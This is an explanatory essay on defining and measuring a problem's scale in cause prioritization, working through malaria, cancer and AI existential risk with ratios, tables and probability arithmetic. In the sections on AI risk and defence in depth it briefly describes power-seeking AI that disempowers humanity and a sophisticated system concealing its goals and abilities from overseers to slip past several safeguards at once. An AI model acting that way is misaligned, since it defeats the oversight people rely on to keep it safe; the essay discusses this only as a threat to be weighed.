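# Defining and measuring the scale of a problem in cause prioritization

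## What scale means and what it is used for

Cause prioritization compares world problems, such as malaria, climate change or the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, to decide where the next dollar or the next year of somebody's career would do the most good. People who do this usually ask how big, how solvable and how neglected each problem is. The first question is about scale, which many writers call importance. A problem's scale is how much better the world would be if the problem were fully solved.

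Few donors start from such a comparison. Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker formerly named Open Philanthropy, says in *Strategic Cause Selection* that philanthropists tend to pick a cause because of familiarity, emotional connection or recent news, and only then carefully study which grants to make within it. It thinks the choice of cause matters more than any later decision. In *Effective Altruism*, the philosopher William MacAskill treats this comparison as a duty, arguing that well-off people ought to help others and do so in the most effective way.

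The main reason for using numbers is that intuition is a poor guide to size. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a chapter by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, recounts how the physicist David MacKay tested a journalist's suggestion that Britons save energy by unplugging their phone chargers. MacKay estimated that if nobody ever left a charger plugged in again, British energy use would fall by at most 0.01%. Insulating homes would save over 900 times as much. The chapter also cites a well-known survey in which people offered about the same amount of money to save 2,000 birds from oil spills as to save 200,000, a pattern psychologists call scope neglect.

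### The three ratios

What a donor finally wants to know is how much good one more dollar would do. That is hard to estimate directly, so 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits it into three parts. The EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site for effective altruists, gives each part as a ratio. (ITN stands for importance, tractability and neglectedness.)

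| Factor | Plain question | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Scale, or importance | How good would it be to solve the problem? | good done ÷ % of the problem solved |
| Solvability, or tractability | If resources doubled, what share of the remaining problem would that solve? | % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | How few resources already go to the problem? | % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar |

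Multiply the three, and the middle terms cancel:

(good done ÷ % solved) × (% solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

Suppose a disease causes the loss of 10 million years of healthy life every year, and the world spends $100 million a year on it. Solving 1% of the problem would save 100,000 healthy years. If doubling the spending would solve 10% of the problem, each 1% increase would solve roughly 0.1%. One extra dollar increases spending by a millionth of a percent. Multiplying the three figures, 100,000 × 0.1 × 0.000001, gives 0.01 healthy years per dollar, or $100 per healthy year.

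Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016), in *Effective altruism as mining for gold*, calls the factorization mathematically trivial but defends it as practical, because the pieces are easier to interpret and measure than the whole. The factorization works only if all three ratios describe the same problem. Combining the scale of global health with the neglectedness of malaria, for example, gives a meaningless result.

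### Where the definition came from

The criteria began as a grantmaker's rule of thumb. Holden Karnofsky (2013), in *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, described a search for causes where philanthropic money was unusually scarce relative to the importance and tractability of the problem. GiveWell Labs, a research project at the charity evaluator GiveWell, later became Open Philanthropy. That December, 80,000 Hours' *A framework for strategically selecting a cause* (2013) adopted the factors as "important", "tractable" and "uncrowded". Importance was still loosely defined in that version. It included benefits to people over the next couple of decades, effects on society's long-run prospects, how much progress would help other causes, and what the work would teach about which causes matter most.

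In its May 2014 post *Narrowing down U.S. policy areas*, GiveWell assessed a policy area's importance by how much humanitarian benefit a small, medium or large policy "victory" would bring. It immediately saw a weakness in this approach. Judging what a large victory would look like requires some idea of what is possible, so the measure of importance included a judgment about tractability. GiveWell thought it could distinguish enormously important, reasonably important and relatively unimportant policy areas, but said it had little confidence even in that.

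The formal version came from Cotton-Barratt's attempt to value research on problems of unknown difficulty, in an essay of December 4, 2014 for the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that has since closed. Let z be the total spent on a problem so far, and suppose that one more dollar raises the chance of a solution this year by k/z, where k is a constant. If having the solution this year instead of next year is worth B, then the expected benefit of the dollar is kB/z. Here B corresponds to scale, 1/z to neglectedness and k to tractability. Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce the informal model, and took the match as some evidence that the model was sound.

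In a rough application of the formula to nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt assumed that fusion would be worth $1,000 billion a year, that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. When funding is growing and comes from many sources, the formula becomes the annual benefit times the chance of success, divided by annual spending times the natural logarithm of 100, which is 4.6. That gives about $22 of benefit for each dollar spent. The inputs are guesses, but $22 is far enough above $1 to suggest that fusion deserves a closer look.

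80,000 Hours published its own quantitative framework in April 2016, according to the EA Forum entry, and settled on the names scale, solvability and neglectedness. The framework used the percentage of a problem solved in place of the earlier "victory". This let people value a complete solution without knowing how anyone would achieve it, which is necessary for estimating the scale of a problem as poorly understood as the risk from AI.

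### An easy case: cancer and malaria

Health economists compare diseases using the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. One QALY is a year of life in full health for one person, and a year in a state half as good counts as 0.5. Using data from 2013, 80,000 Hours estimates that by this measure cancer accounts for 8% of the world's ill health and malaria for 2.7%. Cancer is therefore the larger-scale problem, because ending all cancer would improve world health about three times as much as ending all malaria.

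Newer data show a wider gap between cancer and malaria. The Global Burden of Disease study uses disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, which add the years people lose by dying early to the years they live with illness or disability, weighted by severity. Unlike QALYs, which measure health enjoyed, DALYs measure health lost, but the difference hardly matters for comparing rough shares. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025) estimates that the world lost 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023, including 51.6 million, or about 1.8%, to malaria. A companion paper, *The global, regional, and national burden of cancer, 1990-2023* (2025), gives 271 million, or about 9.7%, for cancer, excluding the common non-melanoma skin cancers. This is more than five times the figure for malaria.

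The 95% uncertainty interval for malaria runs from 21.4 million to 94.4 million DALYs, so cancer's burden could be anywhere from about three to about thirteen times as large. Cancer ranks higher across that whole range, and a comparison usually needs only a ranking and a rough ratio. 80,000 Hours advises readers not to aim for anything more precise than a factor of ten.

The case is easy because people fall ill with both diseases every year and researchers can estimate how many. They can also measure both diseases in the same unit. The victims are people alive today, and nobody disputes that eliminating either disease would be good.

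### Why a large scale is not enough

None of this shows that a donor should choose cancer over malaria, because a difference in funding can outweigh a difference in scale. Coefficient Giving illustrates this with tuberculosis. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people, but cancer research gets over $80 billion a year, while tuberculosis research gets about $800 million, or about a hundredth as much. If deaths stand in for scale and the two diseases are equally solvable, an extra dollar for tuberculosis research does about twelve times as much good as one for cancer research.

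A large and neglected problem is not worth working on if it can't be solved. A perpetual motion machine would be very valuable, and almost nobody is working on one, but it is impossible, so extra effort would achieve nothing. Ageing is a less clear-cut example. 80,000 Hours attributes almost two thirds of global ill health to it in some way and finds only a handful of institutes working on its causes, yet many scientists expect it to be very hard to do anything about. 80,000 Hours considers this a major reason not to work on ageing now, though it allows that the problem's size and neglect could still outweigh the difficulty.

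Scale should arguably still carry more weight than solvability. In Cotton-Barratt's model, the amount of work still needed to solve a problem enters only through a logarithm. Among problems that people might plausibly solve, and that might turn out to be easy, that part of solvability rarely changes the answer by more than a factor of about ten, while scale and neglectedness can differ by factors of thousands. This argument does not cover problems that are impossible or certain to take a very long time, which people need to rule out first. Over the last decade, Coefficient Giving has also come to put significantly more weight on importance, partly because tractability proved hard to judge a few years ahead.

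Cotton-Barratt separates how much the world as a whole should spend on a problem from how much good the next dollar would do. Scale is relevant to both questions but isn't enough to answer either. For example, climate change may deserve an enormous amount of total spending and still be a poor choice for one more donor, because so many people already work on it.

### What makes AI risk hard to size

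The worry about advanced AI is that it could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. People might lose control of systems more capable than themselves, or some group might use such systems to seize power permanently. This problem has none of the features that made cancer and malaria easy to compare.

A catastrophe that may never happen has no yearly toll to look up, so the usual tool is expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. 80,000 Hours applies it to solutions, scoring a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it. It concedes that a risk-averse person might not value the two equally, but treats the rule as a good approximation. The same arithmetic works for harms. If AI had a 1% chance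 of killing all of the roughly 8 billion people now alive, the expected deaths would be 80 million, nearly eight years of cancer deaths at the 2023 rate. At 0.1% they would be 8 million, less than one year's. Nobody can observe which probability is closer to the truth, and the estimate of scale is proportional to the one chosen.

Estimates of scale also depend on whose losses count. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent the existence of everyone who might have come later. The present-generation framing counts only effects on people alive now, while the longtermist framing also counts the people, or the value, that the future could hold. The choice reflects a dispute in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. On a person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another only if it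 is worse for somebody, so failing to create happy people wrongs no one. On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, so the absence of future people with good lives is a loss like any other.

The framing and the ethical view do not have to go together. A person who accepts the total view may still consider only the present generation because forecasts about the far future seem worthless. 80,000 Hours takes the longtermist side, so it assesses scale by asking which issues matter most for future generations, and it invites readers with other values to use their own definition. The choice makes little difference to a first estimate for malaria, since the years of healthy life at stake belong mostly to people alive now or born soon, but for extinction it can outweigh every other number in the calculation.

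The last difficulty is that AI also does good. Eliminating malaria would take away nothing worth keeping, but a world without advanced AI might lack medicines, wealth and knowledge that the technology would have brought. In a talk comparing doing good to mining for gold, Cotton-Barratt gives the example of dynamite, which extracts a lot of gold quickly but destroys some of it permanently. Either a ban on dynamite or a safe drill that works just as fast would stop the destruction, but the drill would be far more valuable to the miners. Anyone estimating the scale of the AI problem therefore has to state whether solving it means a world with safe AI or a world without advanced AI, because the two differ by everything the technology would have provided.

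## Deciding how much of the problem to count

Scale is the value of solving the whole problem, but hardly anyone who gives to a malaria charity expects to end malaria, and nobody who takes a job in AI safety expects to remove the danger alone. An assessor therefore has to choose early on whether to count the whole problem or only the part that the next dollar or worker could plausibly reach. Either choice can give the right answer, but the most common mistake is to use one for scale and the other for solvability.

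### The bottleneck objection

In the EA Forum post *How scale is often misused as a metric*, Joey (2018) argues that the total size of a problem usually doesn't matter, because some other limit stops the work long before the whole problem is solved. For example, if the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bednets, has money for 10 million nets a year, it makes no difference whether the world needs 20 million or 500 million. A billionaire could remove the funding limit, but the charity would then face another, such as the number of good partners to work with or the political stability of the countries still without nets.

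The same goes for an animal charity that can raise only $100,000. The number of suffering animals doesn't matter to it as long as there are more than $100,000 can help. Animal suffering affects far more individuals than malaria does, but Joey thinks the animal cause may reach its limits sooner because it is less popular, less well funded and less well understood. A lack of skills or knowledge can also limit a charity. A surgery charity would run short of surgeons before patients, and wild animals may suffer enormously without anybody knowing how to help most of them.

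Charity Entrepreneurship's *Why we look at the limiting factor instead of the problem scale* compares surgeries with vaccinations. The charity incubator expects a shortage of talent to limit surgeries far earlier than any shortage would limit vaccinations. Even if surgery were a problem ten times as large, affecting 200 million people, the extra size would not matter if limits on talent, logistics and money stopped the work before it reached 20 million.

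Several readers objected in the comments on Joey's post. One pointed out that nobody uses scale alone, and that solvability and neglectedness already account for bottlenecks. Another said that the cost of preventing every case of malaria belongs under tractability, while scale concerns only how many people would benefit and by how much. A defender of the post answered that in practice people award points for a problem's total size and then judge tractability separately, without asking how much of the problem could be solved. A critic replied that, if so, the fault was in how people divide the world into problems, not in the concept of scale.

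The bednet example shows that both sides are partly right. If each net counts as one unit of good and the world needs 20 million nets, then 10 million nets solve 50% of the problem, and 50% of 20 million is 10 million. If the world needs 500 million, the same 10 million nets solve 2%, and 2% of 500 million is again 10 million. The size of the problem cancels out, as Joey thinks it should, and it does so within the ordinary framework, as the critics say. But it cancels out only if the assessor expresses solvability as a share of the whole problem. An assessor who rates malaria as highly tractable because nets work, and then multiplies by the full burden of the disease, counts the benefit of nets that the charity will never buy.

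Total size can still matter a little when a limit applies. A malaria charity that can reach 10 million people has more high-mortality areas to choose from if it is choosing among 500 million people than among 20 million. A limit on one organization also doesn't limit the whole cause, and large funders can sometimes pay to remove bottlenecks that a small charity has to accept. Coefficient Giving, a large funder, favours very large problems even when they are hard.

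Joey allows an exception that covers AI risk. If an action has a small chance of helping everybody affected, for example by raising the chance of ending factory farming by 0.000001%, then it is right to count the whole population. Joey thinks few real projects are like this and warns against overestimating one's chances. That warning applies to AI too, but work that lowers the risk of human extinction lowers it for everyone alive, not just for 10 million people.

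In the discussion under his 80,000 Hours problem profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022), Benjamin Hilton mentioned that work on AI risk is short of senior people who could mentor newcomers. A bottleneck like this makes the problem less solvable because it limits how far extra money can lower the probability of catastrophe, but it has no effect on scale because the catastrophe would still kill as many people.

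### Counting a slice

80,000 Hours allows an assessor to value solving 10% of a problem instead of all of it, so long as the other two factors are treated consistently. Suppose that solving a whole problem would be worth 100 units, and that doubling the money spent on it would solve 2% of it. If all of that progress would come in one solvable part worth 20 units, the same money would solve 10% of that part. Both calculations value the progress at 2 units.

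| What the assessor counts | Value of a full solution | Share solved by doubling resources | Good done |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole problem | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| The reachable slice | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| The whole for scale, the slice for solvability | 100 | 10% | 10 |

The first two rows describe the same work and agree. The last row is five times too high because the whole is five times as large as the slice. The opposite mistake, multiplying 20 by 2%, would give 0.4, which is five times too low. Both errors grow as the slice gets smaller.

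The spending figure also has to match the part of the problem being counted. The table assumes that all the money goes to the slice. Suppose instead that the world spends $10 million on the whole problem but only $5 million on the slice, and that another $5 million would solve 10% of the slice, producing 2 units of good. An assessor who kept the 10% but used $10 million as the cost of doubling spending would report half the true return.

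The relation between the factors can be shown on a graph with total resources on the horizontal axis and good done on the vertical axis. The curve rises steeply at first, then levels off at a height equal to the problem's scale. Neglectedness describes the current position along the horizontal axis, which depends on current spending. Everything else that makes progress easy or hard, such as political opposition or the need for many countries to cooperate, determines the shape of the curve. The slope at the current position is the good done by one more dollar.

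In symbols, let V be the value of solving the whole problem, R the amount spent so far, and p(r) the share solved once total spending reaches r. The slope at R is then V × p′(R), where p′ is the rate at which the share solved rises with spending. This can be split into the three familiar factors:

V × [R × p′(R)] × (1/R)

These are, in order, scale, solvability and neglectedness. If an assessor counts only a fraction s of the value, scale falls to sV. The same progress is then a larger share of a smaller total, so solvability rises to R × p′(R) ÷ s. The two changes cancel for any s. In the table, s is 0.2.

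A bottleneck on this graph is a flat stretch of the curve. If a donor cannot get past it, how high the curve might climb afterwards does not matter. Some curves have no obvious top. Economic growth, for instance, has no finished state, so it is hard to say what "solving" it would be worth. A donor can still value a particular period of faster growth and estimate how much more likely a piece of research would make it. A donor who can estimate the slope directly like this does not need to measure the whole problem.

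For AI risk, the direct estimate is usually harder. Few people have any sense of how much safer the world would be if AI safety research received another $1,000, so estimating scale separately is still useful.

### When a share of the work is not a share of the value

Counting part of a problem is safe only if the assessor knows what that part is worth. For many problems, though not all, 10% of the cases or of the necessary work carries roughly 10% of the value. For example, halving the number of people with a painful but non-infectious disease does about half as much good as curing everyone.

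Much of the benefit of eradicating an infectious disease comes only once the last case is gone, because countries can then stop vaccinating and watching for outbreaks, and the disease cannot return from a place where it was still spreading. Suppose eradication is worth 100 units, of which 40 come evenly from reducing the number of cases and 60 come only when the disease disappears. Halving the number of cases is then worth 20 units, where a proportional rule would give 50. Eliminating the final 1% of cases is worth 60.4. Work on vaccines, fusion power and other breakthrough technologies can follow the same pattern, because much of the benefit arrives only when the technology works.

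Safeguards against dangerous AI could fit either of two opposite patterns. In one, the first few safeguards provide most of the value. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* describes a strategy called defence in depth, in which developers use several kinds of protection that each have weaknesses but may be robust together. As a simplified example, suppose that a dangerous system would certainly cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and that each of five safeguards independently has a 50% chance of stopping it. The first safeguard cuts the risk from 100% to 50%, while the fifth cuts it only from about 6% to 3%.

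Suppose instead that safety requires all five safeguards to work, and each again has a 50% chance. The chance of a good outcome is then only about 3%. Making one safeguard perfect raises it to about 6%, a gain of 3 percentage points. Once four are perfect, perfecting the fifth raises it from 50% to 100%. In both cases you could call one safeguard a fifth of the solution, but it can add anywhere from 3 to 50 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, depending on the pattern and the order.

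People who think a single flaw in a superhuman system's goals would be fatal have something like the second pattern in mind. Defence in depth assumes the first pattern, but the safeguards may not be independent. 80,000 Hours notes that a sophisticated system might conceal its goals and abilities from its overseers. If the same deception got past several safeguards at once, having five would give much less protection than the calculation suggests.

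Measuring progress by the change in expected value avoids this problem. A project that raises the chance of eradicating the disease by 10 percentage points is credited with a tenth of the 60 units, plus any good it does by reducing cases along the way. For AI, the relevant figure is how much a project lowers the probability of catastrophe. The fraction of a research agenda it completes is a poor measure of that. With expected value as the measure, a slice is by definition a share of the value, so the cancellation works again.

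### Narrow problems and broad ones

How narrowly a problem is defined affects its score. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones. For example, combating malaria looks more pressing than improving global health, because malaria is an especially promising area within it. Likewise, improving health in Kenya looks better than improving it in Costa Rica.

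How broadly a problem is defined can change how promising it looks, because a broad definition averages over the problem's parts. Suppose a problem has two halves, each worth 50 units of good and each receiving $50 million a year. Doubling the budget would solve 10% of the first half but only 2% of the second, so an extra $50 million would do 5 units of good in the first half and 1 in the second. Doubling both budgets would do 6 units of good for $100 million, or 3 per $50 million. The broad problem therefore looks worse than its first half and better than its second.

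80,000 Hours sees nothing wrong with such results in themselves, but they mislead when somebody compares a narrow problem with a broad one. A donor who found that malaria ranked above "mental health", for example, might have compared the best part of one field with the average of another. They would need to look for the best part of mental health before drawing any conclusion.

There is no natural place to stop narrowing a problem. *Why cause area as the unit of analysis* considers treating each person-year of work as a basic unit and calling any set of those units a cause area. Someone could then define a cause containing only the most valuable actions and call it the most important. The claim would be true but useless, because the hard part would be finding out which actions belong to that cause. The same freedom distorts arguments when a critic of a cause points to its least effective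 projects and a supporter points to its best ones. They end up disagreeing about the whole cause without disagreeing about any project.

Defining a problem very narrowly can also inflate its score. Suppose that helping one poor person costs the same as helping any other, and that an assessor treats helping a particular villager, whom no charity has reached, as a separate problem. Spending on that problem is zero, so 1/R is infinite and the problem outranks global poverty, even though a dollar does no more good for this villager than for any other poor person. As a rough safeguard against such inflated scores, 80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1 million already goes to any problem unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise.

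In practice, people limit how much this choice skews comparisons by using categories of roughly similar breadth. *Doing Prioritization Better* finds that, as of 2025, most key organizations in effective altruism use three: global health and development, animal welfare, and global catastrophic risks. These are too broad for choosing a job or a grant, and most of the movement's prioritization work now takes place within them.

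### One AI problem or several

80,000 Hours has defined the scope of the AI problem in more than one way. Hilton's 2022 profile covered any existential catastrophe from AI, whether caused by accident or by deliberate use. Hilton estimated the risk at around 10% over the next 100 years and the number of people working directly on reducing it at about 300. Qureshi (2025), in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*, announced a narrower replacement. It focuses on AI systems that seek power for their own goals and disempower humanity, which the 2022 profile had treated as the main concern but not the only one.

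80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) had already explained the split. As AI advanced, more dangers had come into view, including the possibility that a small group of people might use AI to seize power. The update also made the opposite change for nuclear weapons, folding them into the broader problem of great power conflict. By late 2026, 80,000 Hours listed loss of control and extreme power concentration among its core problems. Its emerging priorities included catastrophic misuse of AI and gradual disempowerment, in which people cede control to AI bit by bit.

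These boundaries greatly affect how neglected a problem looks. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, which makes the case for the whole cluster, estimates that a few thousand people work on its most important challenges. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number working on alignment and control (giving AI systems the right goals, and containing them if that fails) at about 1,000. According to *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working to stop AI from concentrating power in a few hands. This one part looks about a hundred times as neglected as the whole cluster. 80,000 Hours is usually fairly confident that one problem is better to work on than another when its overall score is higher by that much.

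A narrow problem may deserve that advantage, but only if the assessor counts its scale as narrowly as its workforce. An assessor who pairs the probability of an AI catastrophe of any kind with the few dozen people working on power concentration repeats the mistake in the last row of the table. The matching figure is the probability of a catastrophe from power concentration alone, which is smaller and which nobody knows well. 80,000 Hours says it is unsure how likely or severe AI-enabled power grabs could be, but it thinks that working on them might be even more important than working on AI takeover, partly because the area is so neglected.

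The scales of separate problems also may not add up to the scale of the whole. 80,000 Hours allows that power grabs might not be a big additional problem if people dealt adequately with the other problems on its list. As an invented example, suppose that AI poses a 10% risk of catastrophe, with 6 percentage points from loss of control and 4 from power concentration, and that fully solving loss of control would also remove 2 of those 4 points. Solving loss of control alone would then remove 8 points and solving power concentration alone would remove at least 4, so the two scales add up to at least 12, more than the entire risk. If loss of control were already solved, solving power concentration would remove only 2 points.

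Some overlap of this kind is likely because different problems can share remedies. 80,000 Hours suggests information security inside AI companies as a way to stop people from secretly training AI to serve their own interests, and it also recommends information security against power-seeking AI. A company that improves its security may reduce both risks, but an assessment of either risk alone would miss part of the benefit.

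Work on one problem can also make another worse. AI systems that reliably obeyed whoever controlled them would make loss of control less likely, but they could also make it easier for a small group to seize power. One argument 80,000 Hours lists against working on power concentration is that concentrated power could reduce other risks from AI. An assessor who looks at one narrow problem at a time can count a project's benefits for that problem and overlook the harm it does to related ones.

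Even extreme power concentration may be too broad for some decisions. *New 80k problem profile* divides it into outright power grabs, gradual disempowerment and the "intelligence curse", in which governments and companies stop depending on human workers and so lose their reason to look after them. People often work on measures that help with only one of the three, and nobody yet knows how the three compare in importance. Other dangers involve AI but also belong to another problem. For example, 80,000 Hours lists pandemics engineered with AI's help separately from its AI problems.

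How finely to divide the problem depends on the decision. Someone choosing between AI and malaria can start with the whole cluster of AI risks, since they could later move to whichever part seemed best. Choosing between two jobs in AI safety requires estimates for the narrower risks, along with a judgment about how much each job would help with neighbouring ones.

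## What it means to solve a risk that may never happen

Eradicating a disease removes harm that would otherwise continue. If malaria disappeared tomorrow, the people it would have killed next year would live, and the change would show up in health statistics. Removing the risk of an AI catastrophe might make no visible difference. If the risk was 10%, there was a 90% chance that the catastrophe would not have happened anyway. Solving a risk means removing the probability of a catastrophe, so the scale of the problem depends on how large that probability was and how bad the catastrophe would have been.

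### Probability times stakes

The stakes of a catastrophe, L, are the average value lost if it happens. If its probability is p, the expected loss is p × L. The world would gain the same amount in expectation if the risk were removed completely, so p × L is the scale of the problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the same identity and adds that an assessor has to count losses outside the defined event separately. For example, an AI disaster that killed a million people would not appear in an estimate that covers only extinction.

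Two catastrophes with equal stakes can therefore differ enormously in scale. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in ten from AI and about one in a million from an asteroid or comet. Losing humanity's future to an asteroid would be about as bad as losing it to AI, but on these figures the AI problem is 100,000 times as large. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's caveat that he offered the figures only as orders of magnitude, and people disagree widely about the right figure for AI.

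The probability of the risk should enter the calculation exactly once. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive, and that doubling the money spent on safety would lower the risk to 9.5%. That cut of half a percentage point, or 5% of the risk, would prevent 40 million expected deaths.

| Entered as scale | Entered as solvability | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
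| 800 million deaths (probability × stakes) | 5% of the risk | 40 million |
| 8 billion deaths (stakes alone) | 0.5 percentage points | 40 million |
| 8 billion deaths (stakes alone) | 5% of the risk | 400 million |
| 800 million deaths (probability × stakes) | 0.5 percentage points | 4 million |

An assessor who enters the full stakes as scale and measures solvability as a share of the risk has left out the probability, which makes the answer ten times too high for a 10% risk. Including the probability in both factors makes the answer ten times too low. With a 1% risk, either mistake would put the answer off by a factor of a hundred.

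People can count a risk's probability twice even when they aren't calculating anything. Someone who has already used a 10% probability of an AI catastrophe to estimate the problem's scale might add that safety work is unlikely to help, since AI will probably turn out fine without it. That may be true, but the 10% already accounts for it. Solvability concerns only how much of the risk the work would remove. 80,000 Hours separates probability from solvability by scoring the scale of an extinction risk by how much a solution would lower the chance of extinction.

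The difficulty of making AI safe, on the other hand, can properly affect both scale and solvability. Someone who thinks the technical problem is very hard will expect a catastrophe to be more likely, which raises scale, and each extra researcher to achieve less, which lowers solvability. *In some cases if a problem is harder humanity should invest* describes two people who disagree about a risk in this way. Person A's estimate of each additional worker's impact is ten times person B's, yet B probably wants humanity to invest about 10,000 times as much in total as A does. These views are consistent because A expects about a hundred extra people to be enough.

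### What counts as fully solved

As long as people build and run very capable AI systems, some risk of disaster may remain however good the safeguards are. An assessor can still define "solved" as zero risk, provided that solvability is measured as a share of the whole risk, or can count only the part of the risk that people could remove. If the lowest achievable risk is 2%, the removable part of a 10% risk is 8 percentage points. Work that lowers the risk by half a point then solves 5% of the whole risk or 6.25% of the removable part, and both calculations give the same half-point reduction. The economist Charles Jones gives the removable share its own term in a model of spending on AI safety.

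The choice does affect how large the problem seems when someone quotes the scale figure alone. With 8 billion lives at stake, eliminating a 10% risk would save 800 million people in expectation, but if the risk cannot be reduced below 2%, work on it could save at most 640 million in expectation.

A probability also needs a period. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that a single extinction probability can look more precise than it is unless its time horizon, its endpoint and its assumptions about deployment are clear. If a risk stays at h every year, the chance of a catastrophe within n years is

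1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

A steady risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 1% over a decade, 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Over all time it approaches 100%, as does any other risk that never falls. The chance that humanity will eventually go extinct is therefore a poor measure of scale, because it can be close to 100% whether the annual risk is 0.1% or 5%.

A risk and a disease should be compared over the same period. If AI has a 10% chance of killing 8 billion people this century, the expected toll is 800 million deaths. Cancer kills a little over 10 million people a year, so at the current rate it would kill more than a billion over the century. Comparing the century's expected deaths from AI with a single year of cancer deaths would make AI look nearly 80 times as bad. The century is the fairer period for both because a cure for cancer would presumably last.

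Some risks also recur every year, while others may arise only once. A supervolcano could erupt in any year, and getting through this century would not lower the chance of an eruption in the next. The transition to advanced AI might instead be dangerous for only a few years or decades. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models AI's risks together with its effects on economic growth, considers adding the background risk from pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and other causes as a recurring hazard rate. It puts the danger from misaligned AI several orders of magnitude above the background hazard that AI might help reduce.

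The difference matters most for temporary protection. Suppose two risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century. The first falls entirely within the next ten years, while the second continues all century at about 0.105% a year. Perfect protection for the next ten years would remove all 10 percentage points of the first risk but less than 1 point of the second.

AI might not fit either pattern. Each more capable generation of systems could bring new dangers, and the risk of misuse may never go away. Measuring risk over a fixed period can also make a delay look like a solution. If a pause pushed the whole transition past the end of the period, the measured risk would fall to zero even if the transition were just as dangerous when it came. An assessor can avoid this by estimating the chance that humanity ever gets through the transition safely. If a reduction in risk lasts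 beyond the period, its value also depends on how long it lasts and how risky later centuries will be.

### Several risks in the same period

Total existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe from any source. Ord put it at about one in six over the next hundred years. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Total existential risk* explains that people can usually compare specific risks by how much each one adds to this total, because the stakes are roughly equal. The permanent collapse of civilization might be somewhat better or worse than extinction, but both are so much worse than a future in which humanity achieves its potential that the difference between them hardly matters.

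The entry allows two exceptions. A future with astronomical suffering could be far worse than extinction, so a small chance of it might deserve more weight. Some risks, including AI risk, are more likely in worlds with more to gain, and judging them only by how much they add to total risk would ignore that gain.

Let a and b be the probabilities of two independent catastrophes, meaning that the probability of each is the same whether or not the other would happen. Suppose either would end humanity. Humanity escapes both with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), so the total risk is a + b − ab, which is less than the sum of the two probabilities. Eliminating the first risk leaves b, a reduction of a(1 − b), because preventing the first catastrophe changes whether humanity survives only if the second would not have happened.

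Ord works through an extreme case in Appendix D of *The Precipice*. Two independent risks of 90% and 10% give a total risk of 91%. Removing the 90% risk cuts the total to 10%, a drop of 81 percentage points, while removing the 10% risk cuts it only to 90%, a drop of one point. The larger risk is nine times as likely, but eliminating it lowers the total 81 times as much. In general, the ratio between the two reductions equals the ratio between the risks' odds. Here the odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 9, and dividing 9 by 1/9 gives 81.

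The effect nearly disappears when risks are low. Ord's estimates of the risks from AI and engineered pandemics are about 10% and 3%, which combine to 12.7% if they are independent. Removing the AI risk would cut the total by 9.7 percentage points, and removing the pandemic risk by 2.7. Eliminating the AI risk therefore lowers the total 3.6 times as much, hardly more than the 3.3 ratio between the two estimates.

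For equally tractable risks, Ord recommends that the world allocate resources in proportion to each one's contribution to total risk, according to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes. Contributions of 9.7 and 2.7 points would give AI $78 of every $100 and pandemics $22. Using the separate probabilities of 10% and 3% would give $77 and $23. In the extreme case, using contributions instead of separate probabilities would raise the larger risk's share from $90 to almost $99.

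The correction is therefore important mainly for people who are very pessimistic about AI. If AI has a 90% chance of ending humanity this century, eliminating an independent 3% risk from pandemics lowers the total risk by only 0.3 percentage points. But that figure reflects only whether humanity survives the century. If the pandemic would have come in 2035 and the AI catastrophe in 2060, preventing the pandemic would still give people up to 25 more years of life, which matters a great deal in the present-generation framing.

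A whole risk can rarely be removed, so it is more practical to compare cuts of the same size. *What's the best way to allocate resources towards decreasing existential risk?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, considers three existential risks with probabilities of 20%, 10% and 10%. Eliminating one of the 10% risks would raise humanity's chance of surviving all three from 64.8% to 72%, while cutting the 20% risk by 10 percentage points would raise it to 72.9%. According to the post, halving a 20% risk is also more realistic than eliminating a 10% one. The model leaves out work that would lower several risks at once, as the post notes.

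### When risks are correlated

If two risks are not independent, removing one lowers the chance of catastrophe by that risk's probability minus the probability that both would occur. The table applies this to risks of 10% and 3%.

| Relation between the risks | Total risk | Cut from removing the 10% risk | Cut from removing the 3% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two catastrophes never occur in the same future | 13% | 10 points | 3 points |
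| The risks are independent | 12.7% | 9.7 points | 2.7 points |
| The 3% catastrophe occurs only where the 10% one would too | 10% | 7 points | 0 points |

Removing a risk is worth more when it is negatively correlated with other risks. For example, one danger might arise only if AI advances quickly and another only if it stalls. Since the two can't both occur, neither reduces the value of preventing the other. Positive correlation makes removing a risk worth less, because a future spared one catastrophe would often be ended by another.

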